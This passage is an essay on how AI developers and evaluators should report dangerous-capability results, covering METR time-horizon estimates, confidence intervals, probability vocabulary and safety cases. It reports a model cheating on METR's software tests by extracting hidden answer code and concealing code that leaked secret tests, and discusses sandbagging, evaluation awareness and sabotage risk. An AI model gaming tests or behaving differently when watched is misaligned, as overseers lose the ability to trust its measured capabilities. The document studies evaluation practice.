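McCaslin and colleagues nevertheless think that if a model does badly on a very easy test of some skill, evaluators may reasonably conclude that it's weak at that skill overall. This seems right. If a model can't name the basic equipment in a virology laboratory, even after evaluators have tried hard to get it to, it's very unlikely to guide a novice through a whole procedure. Barnett and Thiergart's conclusion is too strong for cases like this one.

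However, the test must be easy for AI models, and test designers mostly know what is easy for humans. Barnett and Thiergart warn that models may have very different strengths and weaknesses from people. The testers also need to have made a serious effort, since GPT-4 Turbo's 5% would have looked like a clear failure too.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that, for misuse, testers only need to draw out more of a model's abilities than attackers will, rather than find everything it could do. Testers can do this if they have a copy without safety training and can fine-tune it, provided that nobody steals the model. They would probably outdo amateurs easily, but might not outdo government hackers. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart thought that actual evaluations fell well short of this standard. The standard also isn't enough for a model that acts on its own against its developer's wishes, because the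 model might use abilities that no human had managed to draw out.

A more practical problem is that strong models no longer fail easy tests. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs some tasks that a model can solve and some that it can't in order to estimate the model's ability. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR estimated that it could complete tasks that take a human programmer 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. If a model hardly ever fails, its developer can't use failures to rule out an ability and may have to treat that ability as present, at least as a precaution.

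### GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheating problem

Even a lower bound is sound only if the successes are genuine. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR estimates how long each software task takes a person, fits a curve to the model's success rate across task lengths, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

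GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same kind of agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

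| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What this assumes about the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | It could not have solved those tasks honestly |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Its honest attempts are a fair guide to the rest |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given | It could have solved those tasks honestly, or cheating is as good as solving |

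The assumptions in the last column are an interpretation, but any of the three numbers would be hard to defend without something like them. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, so it isn't a neutral choice. The upper end of that interval is about five and a half years of full-time work. The highest estimate is also unreliable because only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

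The choice greatly affects what a reader would conclude. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that at 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly as capable as Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it could do almost seven weeks of a programmer's work and would be far ahead of both.

METR published all three figures and said none was a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, could not fully automate AI research, and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based these judgements on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

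METR's report does well by the standard in ICD 203, because readers can see that the judgement doesn't depend on the time horizon. It does less well on the linchpins, because METR doesn't publish OpenAI's scores or explain what would follow if cheating had inflated those too. The trend is also weak support, since this particular model may not be on it. METR's conclusion may well be correct, but the evidence readers can inspect is weaker than the confident wording suggests.

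METR handled another judgement better. It had seen the model cheat, and OpenAI had told it about incidents in which the model concealed misbehaviour. METR found this somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious misalignment. That assumes serious misalignment would be about as visible as cheating on a test. METR said it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. Both more and less misbehaviour could therefore be bad news, and METR admitted that an ordinary test before release can't settle the matter and that evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

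### Is any measurement free of judgement?

A sceptic could object that calling a score "evidence" gives the evaluator's opinions an authority they don't deserve. The case of GPT-5.6 Sol seems to support this. If METR had to decide what counts as cheating before it could calculate a score, the score was partly a judgement from the start. The objection also applies to models that don't cheat, because somebody chose the tasks and the people timed on them, and different choices would have given different numbers. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, complains that METR's tasks are unrealistic, since software can mark them automatically, mistakes in them rarely have consequences, and they rarely involve working with others. He also says that the human completion times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers.

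The distinction between evidence and judgement can be useful even though every measurement involves some judgement, because a statement can be a judgement at one level and evidence at the next. The transcript records that GPT-5.6 Sol extracted some source code. METR judged that this was cheating, then used that judgement as evidence when it estimated the model's time horizon. The time horizon can in turn be evidence for a judgement about whether the model could automate AI research. Intelligence analysts similarly treat a translated phone call as information, although a translator had to interpret it.

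Readers who disagree with a conclusion can then trace it back to the step they reject. Someone who thinks METR's cheating rule is too strict can use one of the other two estimates. Someone worried about hacking might ignore all three estimates and look at the cheating itself, because getting hidden code out of a test environment is a relevant skill. Neither reader could have done this if METR had published only the 11.3-hour estimate.

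An evaluator can't describe every choice behind a number, so the linchpin rule is a reasonable way to decide which ones to include. A choice belongs in the main text if another defensible choice would change the conclusion. The treatment of cheating clearly belongs there, since it changes the time horizon by a factor of more than 20. If the estimates differ this much, the developer shouldn't present any one of them in an executive summary as the model's score.

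Measurements will probably rely more on judgement as models become too capable for tests that a computer can mark. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newer results from November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, including one in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's employees scored the designs and considered none of them useful. This is evidence about what the models can do, but it consists of the opinions of people who design evaluations for a living. To assess how reliable those opinions are, readers need to know how many people scored each design, how often they agreed, and whether they knew that an AI had written it.

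## Stating likelihood, confidence and statistical uncertainty

A report should state how far its measurements and judgements could be wrong, and why. Many reports use one word, such as "confident", to express likelihood, confidence and statistical uncertainty, although these are different things.

A *confidence interval* is a range that shows how far a measured score could differ from the true score through chance. If evaluators repeated a test many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true score. *Likelihood* is how probable the report's authors think an event or state of affairs is. *Analytic confidence* is how well they think their evidence and reasoning support a judgement.

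Analysts can be very confident in a middling likelihood. *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2012) gives the example of a coin. An analyst should be highly confident that the chance of heads is 50%, because inspecting the coin more closely would hardly change that estimate. An analyst who says 50% because she has no idea should expect the next piece of evidence to change her estimate a lot.

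The developer in the virology example could report all three like this:

> The model answered 61 of 100 troubleshooting questions correctly (95% confidence interval: 51% to 71%). It is likely (about 70%) that biology graduates with the model would rescue more failed experiments in a laboratory trial than graduates with only the internet. We have low confidence in this estimate, because our only trial had 15 people in each group and used an older model.

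The interval treats the 100 questions as a random sample of similar questions. It doesn't include the uncertainty in the virologists' average of 45%, which the developer should report separately. The 70% is a forecast that someone could check by running the trial, and in the last sentence the developer warns readers that the forecast might change a lot. If the developer had written only "We have moderate confidence that the model helps novices", readers couldn't tell whether this meant a 60% likelihood based on good evidence or a 90% likelihood based on poor evidence.

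### Three successes in ten attempts

In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

The observed success rate is 30%, but the true rate, meaning the share of successes over a very large number of attempts, could be quite different. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability of exactly k successes in n attempts is

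P(k) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. For three successes in ten, C(10, 3) is 120.

The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval excludes true success rates that would make the observed result too unlikely. Its lower end, about 7%, is the true rate at which three or more successes in ten attempts would happen only 2.5% of the time. Its upper end, about 65%, is the rate at which three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. Ten attempts with this result therefore can't distinguish a model that succeeds about 7% of the time from one that succeeds about 65% of the time.

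The institute printed the count without an interval, but readers can calculate one from the count, which they couldn't have done if it had written only "30%".

Small samples matter even more when a model fails every time. Suppose it had completed the attack in none of its ten attempts. The probability of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰, and setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

If a model fails all ten attempts at an attack, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its success rate is 26%. A developer who reported that the model "cannot complete the attack" would be overstating this result. At a success rate of 26%, an attacker would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The developer would need 59 failures in a row to get the upper bound below 5%, and 299 to get it below 1%. That would be expensive, since the institute allowed each attempt up to 100 million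 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

Small samples also make it hard to compare models. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes the institute's report in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10. If the two versions were equally good and nine of the 20 attempts succeeded, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time, so the apparent doubling is weak evidence of progress. The newer version also completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, and this is better evidence.

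The institute also reported that the first version completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. This average is more informative than a count of complete attacks because it also counts partial progress. But ten attempts at 32 steps are not 320 independent observations, since a model that gets stuck early never reaches the later steps.

All these calculations deal only with chance. The interval from 7% to 65% is for repeated attempts at one simulated network under the institute's conditions, so a thousand more attempts would narrow it without showing how the model would do on a different network. The interval also leaves out two differences between the test and a real attack, whose effects no statistical formula can combine. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real target could be harder. But the model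 was still improving with more tokens when it reached the limit, so an attacker with a larger token budget might do better.

The institute expressed its uncertainty in words. It concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### Fixing numbers to words

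Analysts can't calculate the likelihood of most judgements from a count of successes, so they tend to express it in words. In March 1951, an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what odds this meant. Kent answered 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which shocked the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

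Kent and a colleague first tried to attach odds to eleven common phrases, but decided that the distinctions were too fine for their evidence. They then started from the numbers, dividing the odds into five bands and giving each a word. "Probable", for example, meant about 75%, give or take 12 points. They reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned modifiers such as "serious" or "distinct". Colleagues whom Kent called "poets" resisted, and he gave up on an agreed vocabulary.

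Kent's rule about "possible" would still be useful in AI reports. He counted "could", "may" and "might" as synonyms for it, so "the model could help a novice" would mean only that the chance isn't zero. A developer that thinks the chance is 40% should give that figure.

ICD 203 now has a seven-band scale. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses a different scale. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets it out for the scientists who write the panel's reports.

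| ICD 203 terms | Range | Nearest IPCC term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
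| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |

The IPCC's ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". This lets scientists state a minimum probability without committing to a maximum. Intelligence analysts have to choose a single band. An event with a 40% chance is "unlikely" to an intelligence analyst and "about as likely as not" to a climate scientist, so an AI developer that uses either scale needs to tell readers which one.

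### Confidence levels without a definition

ICD 203 doesn't allow analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, as in "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely." According to a 2019 study that ODNI released in 2024, senior readers had complained that such sentences were confusing. In 2013, a deputy director, Robert Cardillo, ordered separate statements for the most prominent reports, and the rule became part of the directive in 2015.

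A 2007 intelligence estimate on Iran's nuclear programme shows why the rule was needed. The estimate carefully defined likelihood and confidence as different things, but then used "confidence" 19 times to say how probable something was. For example, it stated "moderate confidence" that Iran had not restarted its weapons programme. Friedman and Zeckhauser ask whether this meant a 20% or a 60% chance that the programme was running.

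Some critics think that likelihood and confidence can't be separated. In *Estimative Language, Then and Now*, the arms-control expert Lewis (2008) objected to the same estimate's low-confidence judgement that Iran had "probably" imported some weapons-usable material. He asked how evidence that deserves little confidence could make something probable.

Analysts can reasonably have low confidence in a judgement that something is "probable", if "probable" means something like 60%. A weak source might move an analyst from 50% to 60%, and she could reasonably expect the next one to move her back. But Lewis is right about extreme probabilities. The ODNI study gives an invented example in which analysts say that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow and that they have low confidence in this judgement. The study calls this nonsensical. If the analysts' evidence is that poor,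 they shouldn't be almost certain.

Stating likelihood and confidence in separate sentences doesn't help if "moderate confidence" has no agreed meaning. The 2007 version of ICD 203 required confidence levels without defining them. Most agencies agreed on three levels, high, moderate and low, but not on the criteria. They all emphasised the quality of the sources, while only some considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. The current version lets analysts base confidence on the evidence, the logic and their understanding of the topic, but it doesn't define the boundary between "moderate" and "high". The ODNI study suggests that analysts simply chose "moderate" for most reports.

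The IPCC has a more explicit method. Its teams rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and separately rate the agreement as low, medium or high. They use these two ratings to judge their confidence on a five-point scale from very low to very high, and explain their reasons in the text. When the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they give only the two ratings. Mastrandrea and colleagues allow some flexibility, so two teams with the same ratings could choose different confidence levels, but readers can see what each team based its choice on.

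A developer could adopt this method quite easily. In the virology example, it could write that the evidence on practical help to novices is limited, because it consists of one small trial of an older model. Agreement is harder to rate. Climate scientists judge it across a large published literature, whereas a developer's staff share the same data, employer and launch date, so their agreement is worth less. A developer should therefore count outsiders' views too. METR and Anthropic, for instance, disagreed about the pace of AI research at the company, so an honest rating of agreement could not be "high".

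Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that each author write down an estimate before the discussion. A safety team could do this in ten minutes and publish the range of answers. Readers would learn more from that range than from the word "moderate".

The IPCC's method is less suitable in one respect, because it generally calls for stating a likelihood only when confidence is at least high. This protects readers from poorly supported numbers, but a company has to decide whether to release a model even when the evidence is poor. ICD 203 seems better here because it lets analysts give a rough probability and then explain in the next sentence why it might be wrong.

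### How people understand probability words

People don't necessarily use or read words the way an official scale defines them. Wark's early survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement about "probable" and its synonyms but much disagreement about other terms.

*Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis* (Dhami, 2018) tested how 26 British intelligence analysts put chances into words. The analysts saw eleven circles with different proportions of black and grey, and described the chance that a spinning pointer would stop on black. They used 145 different phrases. "Unlikely" covered chances from 10% to 40%, and "possible" covered 10% to 60%. Nobody used "roughly even chance", the official American term for the middle of the scale.

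The analysts all came from one organisation, and the probabilities of a spinner's outcomes are known, unlike the probability of a war. But Dhami also describes a similar study by Thomas Wallsten and colleagues, who collected 170 phrases from 119 CIA analysts, so her result is unlikely to be specific to one organisation.

In another experiment that Dhami summarises, Ho, Budescu, Dhami and Mandel asked 61 Canadian and British analysts how well various percentages could replace the terms on the American and British scales. The analysts put the terms in roughly the official order but gave them different percentages. So readers of a report can probably tell that "very unlikely" means a lower probability than "unlikely", but not what percentage either term stands for.

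How people interpret a probability phrase also depends on the event it describes. David Mandel found that analysts and students gave the same phrase a higher probability when it described a military operation failing than when it described one succeeding. Mastrandrea and colleagues also note evidence that readers adjust a phrase's meaning according to how serious the consequences seem. Readers might take "unlikely" to mean 40% for an epidemic but 20% for a good exam result. This is awkward for reports on dangerous capabilities, where nearly every event is bad.

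Words can convey likelihood reasonably well if organisations choose them carefully. Mandel also found that students' average interpretation of a Canadian intelligence unit's phrases was close to the intended meaning. But many individual students may still have misread the phrases, and people who decide whether to release a model may interpret them differently. When Dhami wrote her paper, nobody knew whether the real readers of intelligence reports understood the official terms correctly.

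A developer can avoid much of this trouble by printing the number beside the likelihood term every time, instead of relying on a glossary. Kent felt he had to remind readers that "unlikely" still meant about a one-in-four chance. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest stating both the chance that an event will happen and the chance that it won't, because people react differently to a 10% chance of dying and a 90% chance of surviving.

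### Whether finer numbers add information

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recommends adding numbers to verbal descriptions of likelihood, even on subjects as complex as world politics. It disagrees with the objection some people raise that a word such as "unlikely" is precise enough because nobody can distinguish a 30% chance from a 40% chance of a political event.

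Friedman and colleagues rounded 888,328 numerical forecasts from a large geopolitical forecasting tournament to match common verbal categories, including those recommended to intelligence analysts. This consistently made the forecasts less accurate.

On the ICD 203 scale, 21% and 44% both become "unlikely". If events that forecasters put at 44% happen about twice as often as those they put at 21%, replacing the numbers with the word loses useful information. Rounding would do no harm if the differences within a band were just noise, so the loss of accuracy shows that the finer numbers contained some knowledge.

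Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that coarse categories discard the beliefs of the most accurate and thoughtful forecasters. Her colleague Jeffrey Friedman added that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events.

These results apply most directly to forecasts that someone can later check, such as a developer's forecast of a benchmark score. They are much weaker evidence that anyone can tell a 0.1% chance of an AI-assisted epidemic from a 0.01% chance.

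### Catastrophes below the bottom of the scale

The lowest band on the ICD 203 scale is 1% to 5%, which is far too high to describe the likelihood of many harms in AI reports. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 0.01% chance per year that its model will contribute to an epidemic that kills a million people, which means 100 expected deaths a year. If the developer calls this "almost no chance", a reader who looks up the term will think the chance is at least 1%, which means at least 10,000 expected deaths a year. The IPCC's "exceptionally unlikely" covers 0.01%, but it also covers 0.9% and one in a billion.

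A phrase such as "very low but not negligible" is even less helpful because it isn't on either scale. One reader might take it to mean 2% and another 0.001%. If the developer later wrote "low", readers couldn't tell how much the estimate had changed. "Negligible" also mixes up likelihood with importance, since a 0.1% chance may be negligible for a minor data leak but not for an epidemic. Whether a risk is small enough to accept depends on the break-even probability for release, which depends on the harms and benefits.

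For rare catastrophes, a developer should give an order of magnitude and define the event and the period. It could write, "We estimate a 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 chance that, in its first year, this model will contribute to an attack that kills more than 1,000 people." The range is wide, but readers can compare it with another risk or another developer's estimate, and an outside expert can argue that it's too low.

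Low confidence matters especially here, because it should raise a very small estimate. Suppose the developer's analysis gives a risk of 0.01%, but there is a 5% chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk would be 1%. The overall risk is then

0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 1% ≈ 0.06%

That is six times the original figure, and most of it comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong. When a developer reports "0.01%, with moderate confidence", readers have to do this calculation themselves, without the numbers they need. The developer should include its doubts about the analysis in the likelihood and explain them in a separate statement about confidence.

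If the developer can't estimate the odds of an event even to an order of magnitude, it can follow Kent and call the event "possible", without a modifier, and say that it can't estimate the odds. This is a useful warning if the developer does it rarely. Kent noticed that it is harder to admit being unable to give an estimate when the reader is powerful. Officials would tell his analysts that the figures were essential, and that if the analysts refused, the officials would ask less competent people.

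### Confidence in a safety case

Some researchers want developers to calculate confidence from the structure of their argument. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, for a claim that a system is safe enough. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) points out that such claims are usually binary, for example "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Executives then have to guess how sure the developer is.

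The proposal adapts Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases. Its example is an *inability argument*, in which a developer argues that its model isn't capable enough to cause the harm. The developer splits this claim into smaller ones, for example that the model wouldn't help attackers with conventional cyberattacks even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. The developer then checks that the main claim follows from the smaller ones, estimates the probability that each of the most basic claims is true, and combines these probabilities into an overall figure.

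Critics inside and outside the company also search for *defeaters*, which are reasons the argument might fail. The developer decides which to investigate first based on how likely each one is to hold up, how much it would damage the argument and how much work it would take to resolve.

Barrett and colleagues tried two ways of combining the probabilities on a small part of a cyber safety case with seven components. The product method multiplies them, which assumes that the components are independent. The other method adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 100%. Both show that a developer needs about 99.3% confidence in each component to reach 95% overall:

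0.993⁷ ≈ 95.2%

100% − 7 × 0.7% = 95.1%

If a conclusion depends on seven components, each held with 90% confidence, multiplying the confidences gives 48%, while subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100% gives 30%. The second method is more pessimistic, but it gives a valid minimum however the doubts are related. The first may give the wrong answer if the same mistake could undermine several components at once.

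These figures are the probability that every step of the argument is true, not the probability that the model is safe, because a harmless model can have a bad safety case. Still, they show how difficult it is to rule out a catastrophe this way. To keep the total doubt below one in 1,000, a developer would need about 99.986% confidence in each of the seven components. It is hard to imagine evidence about attackers' behaviour that could support such a figure, and a full safety case would have many more components.

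Barrett and colleagues suggest two ways for a developer to reach higher confidence. It could support the same claim with several different arguments. If two arguments each have an 80% chance of being sound and their flaws are independent, there is a 96% chance that at least one is sound. But arguments from one company often share assumptions, so the real gain would probably be smaller. The developer could also make a more modest claim, which it might be able to defend with much higher confidence. For example, it could claim that the probability of cyber damage above a stated amount is no more than a stated percentage.

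The weakest part of the proposal is its source of probabilities. Barrett and colleagues suggest a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately and revise them after seeing the others' reasons. In their version, language models play all the experts. They argue that this makes the process reproducible and potentially more transparent than asking people. It may, but a reproducible estimate can still be wrong, and models with similar training data may agree because they share the same misconceptions. Before relying on the estimates, a developer would have to show that the models are accurate on similar questions with known answers.

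Barrett and colleagues admit that confidence is hard to quantify, but they found that trying to quantify it can improve the safety case. That seems to be the best reason to use their method. A developer that has to write a probability next to each component will soon notice which one it can't defend, even if it never publishes the total.

### The charge of false precision

One of Kent's colleagues accused him of trying to give language a "bogus precision", and analysts still make the same complaint. According to Dhami, Canadian analysts were reluctant to use numbers partly because they thought numbers would mislead readers, and partly because they worried that managers would use them to score analysts' performance. The risk of misleading readers is a good reason for caution, but the possibility of scoring is closer to a reason for using numbers, since readers benefit from knowing whose estimates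 tend to be right.

One complaint is that estimates have too many digits. A developer that puts the risk of an epidemic at 0.037% implies that it can distinguish this from 0.036%, which nobody can. The developer can easily fix this by rounding the figure or giving a range.

The other complaint, that analysts shouldn't use numbers at all for such judgements, is much less convincing, because using words doesn't remove the problem. An analyst who follows ICD 203 and writes "very unlikely" is claiming that the chance is between 5% and 20%. Friedman and Zeckhauser ask why analysts don't simply report the probability they have to estimate to choose the right word. In their sample of 379 declassified intelligence estimates, only 16 expressed any probability in numbers. Critics quoted in the ODNI study make the same complaint about confidence levels, saying that "high" and "moderate" suggest statistical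 authority when nobody has done the calculations.

However, numbers are easier than words to repeat without their context. Kent's office once had to produce tables on how a foreign country might divide nuclear material among weapons that didn't exist yet. The analysts worried that someone would separate the tables from the caveats, so they printed a warning in red across the tables. An AI developer can expect any probability in its report to be separated from its caveats too, since journalists will quote it and the developer's marketing staff may put it in the launch announcement. The developer should therefore publish a range instead of a single figure, and put the main reason for doubt in the next sentence.

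## Alternative explanations, disagreement and changed conclusions

A developer can put a careful confidence interval around a low score and still misunderstand why the score was low. ODNI requires analysts to assess plausible alternative hypotheses and to name signs that would make each one more or less likely. It considers this particularly important when an unlikely event could have severe consequences, which is true of nearly every report on dangerous capabilities. The rule covers what analysts tell readers, so they can follow it without using the analysis of competing hypotheses, which did badly in the experiment Mandel and Tetlock cite.

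### Five explanations of one failed trial

In its system card for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July 2026, Anthropic assessed whether the model had reached CB-2, the threshold for help with new biological or chemical weapons. Opus 5 did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on automated biology tests, and sometimes slightly better. But Anthropic judged Opus 5 the weaker model, partly because of a small trial in protein design.

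Each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that bind a muscle-regulating protein but not a nearly identical related protein. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. An early version of Opus 5 made two attempts at different effort settings. In one, it dropped the requirement to avoid binding the related protein and delivered 17 unranked designs. In the other, it delivered no designs and produced no output for the last eight hours. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 gets stuck checking its own work, which would limit its use for open-ended research.

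At least five explanations could fit a failure like this.

| Explanation | Result that would support it | What the developer should disclose |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the ability | It keeps failing with better instructions, more time and no safeguards | How many attempts it made and how far each one got |
| The testers elicited it poorly | A new prompt, setting or supervisor turns failure into success | The version and settings, and what else the testers tried |
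| The model refused | A copy without refusal training succeeds | How often the model refused or a filter stopped it |
| The model recognised the test and held back | It does better when the same task looks like ordinary work | Any signs of recognition, and how the testers looked for them |
| The test was faulty | The model succeeds once the testers repair the software or the marking | Known errors and any discarded attempts |

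Chance is also hard to rule out with only three attempts in total. If each model could finish such a project one time in three, there would be a 15% chance that Mythos 5 succeeded on its only attempt and Opus 5 failed on its two.

Poor elicitation is the most serious alternative to Anthropic's explanation. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi points out that no smart user would let the model idle for eight hours of a $10,000 study without stepping in. CB-2 is about what a well-resourced team could achieve with the model, and such a team would presumably supervise it. But if only a leading specialist could tell when to step in, the model wouldn't have replaced the specialist, and Anthropic would still be right. Anthropic could test this by repeating the trial with the final version of Opus 5 and supervisors who are competent scientists but not protein designers.

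Refusal seems unlikely, since the project was harmless and the model produced 17 designs in one attempt. Deliberate underperformance also seems unlikely, because Opus 5 matched or beat Mythos 5 on several automated tests for the same threshold, and a model trying to look weak would probably have done badly on those too. Mythos 5's success shows that the project was feasible. A software crash in a single attempt could also look like eight hours of silence, but Anthropic says that Opus 5 was caught in loops of self-checking, so somebody has presumably read the transcripts and would have noticed a crash.

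The remaining explanations are a real weakness in the model, poor elicitation by the testers, or both. Both are possible because a model may have a bad habit that better instructions would partly correct. Only a real weakness would be reassuring, because an attacker might give the model better instructions than the testers did.

Anthropic explained why the high automated scores might overstate Opus 5's usefulness in real research, but in the same passage it didn't consider whether the failed trial understated that usefulness. A developer should examine a reassuring result at least as critically as an alarming one, because people inside the company have little reason to question good news.

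### A suspiciously high score

Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the Virology Capabilities Test, where human experts averaged 0.221. The model may be that good at answering such questions, but leaked answers, cheating, a lenient grader or experts who didn't try hard could also produce this gap.

Testers can check for leaked answers by using new questions. Anthropic did this for two other biology tests, using unpublished data from the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics. On one, a task about RNA sequences, Opus 5's average score beat at least three-quarters of the 57 people who took it. Memorised answers therefore can't explain all of the model's strength in biology, although designing RNA and troubleshooting virology experiments are different skills.

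Testers can detect cheating more easily if they change details that an honest solution can handle. ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark in the same card, replays each attack with the computer's memory arranged differently, so a model that merely copied an address fails. Testers can correct for a lenient grader by having people mark a sample again, and for a weak baseline by paying new experts for correct answers.

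A high score can also come from selection. Anthropic tested several versions of Opus 5 during training and reported the highest score on each biology test to estimate the most the model could do. This is cautious, but it favours lucky results. If five versions were equally good and each score had a standard error of four points, the best score would be nearly five points too high on average. Readers could allow for this if the developer published all five scores.

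### When a model recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It could lead the model to hold back in a test of ability, or to act better in a test of behaviour than it would in ordinary use.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run. The rate can therefore change a great deal during training, so a developer can't assume that an early version of a model recognises tests as often as the final one. The figures come from a single run over a year ago, so they don't show how often current models recognise tests.

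By 2026, developers were discussing evaluation awareness in ordinary model reports. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic reports "elevated levels" of it, though lower than in some other recent models. Anthropic's main countermeasure was building its behavioural tests from real company code and working sessions. It thinks evaluation awareness is unlikely to have significantly undermined its conclusions.

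Anthropic similarly claimed in its August 2026 Risk Report that evaluation awareness only partially undermines its tests of alignment. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) objects that evaluation awareness would undermine the tests much more if the model were dangerously misaligned.

Some invented numbers show why this objection matters. Suppose a behavioural test catches a dangerous model 90% of the time if the model doesn't recognise the test, and 20% of the time if it does. If dangerous models recognise one test in five, the test catches 76% of them. If they recognise nine in ten, it catches only 27%. A developer that measures how often probably harmless models recognise its test may therefore greatly overestimate the share of dangerous models the test would catch.

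A report should say how often the model showed signs of recognising a test, how the testers looked for these signs, and whether the model behaved differently when it showed them. A low rate is only mildly reassuring, because a model might recognise a test without writing anything about it.

### Recording dissent

People who have seen the same results may still disagree about what explains them, and ODNI wants readers to know when they do. An executive should feel more comfortable if five experts all think a risk is low than if three think it very low and two think it serious, but both groups might agree to publish the word "low". If the report records the dissent, the executive can see that difference and which step of the argument to ask about.

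In October 2025, Anthropic published a report on sabotage together with reviews of its argument by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team and by METR. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) judged the risk from Claude Opus 4 to be very low but not negligible. It described the report as a pilot and said that no decision under its Responsible Scaling Policy depended on it yet.

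Anthropic's case included three general claims: Opus 4 was unreliable on highly complex tasks, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next. Anthropic also examined nine ways sabotage might lead to catastrophe.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepts the claim about unreliability and the conclusion that each of the nine routes adds little risk, and "mostly" agrees with the claims about hidden reasoning and dangerous goals. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, written by one of the Anthropic report's authors, says that the internal team disagreed with some of the framing but accepted the overall conclusion.

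METR sorted its objections by severity. A "minor" issue is very unlikely to change the conclusion, a "significant" one makes a claim meaningfully less certain without changing the conclusion, and a "critical" one would probably change it. Other reviewers could usefully do the same, because it shows readers how much each objection matters.

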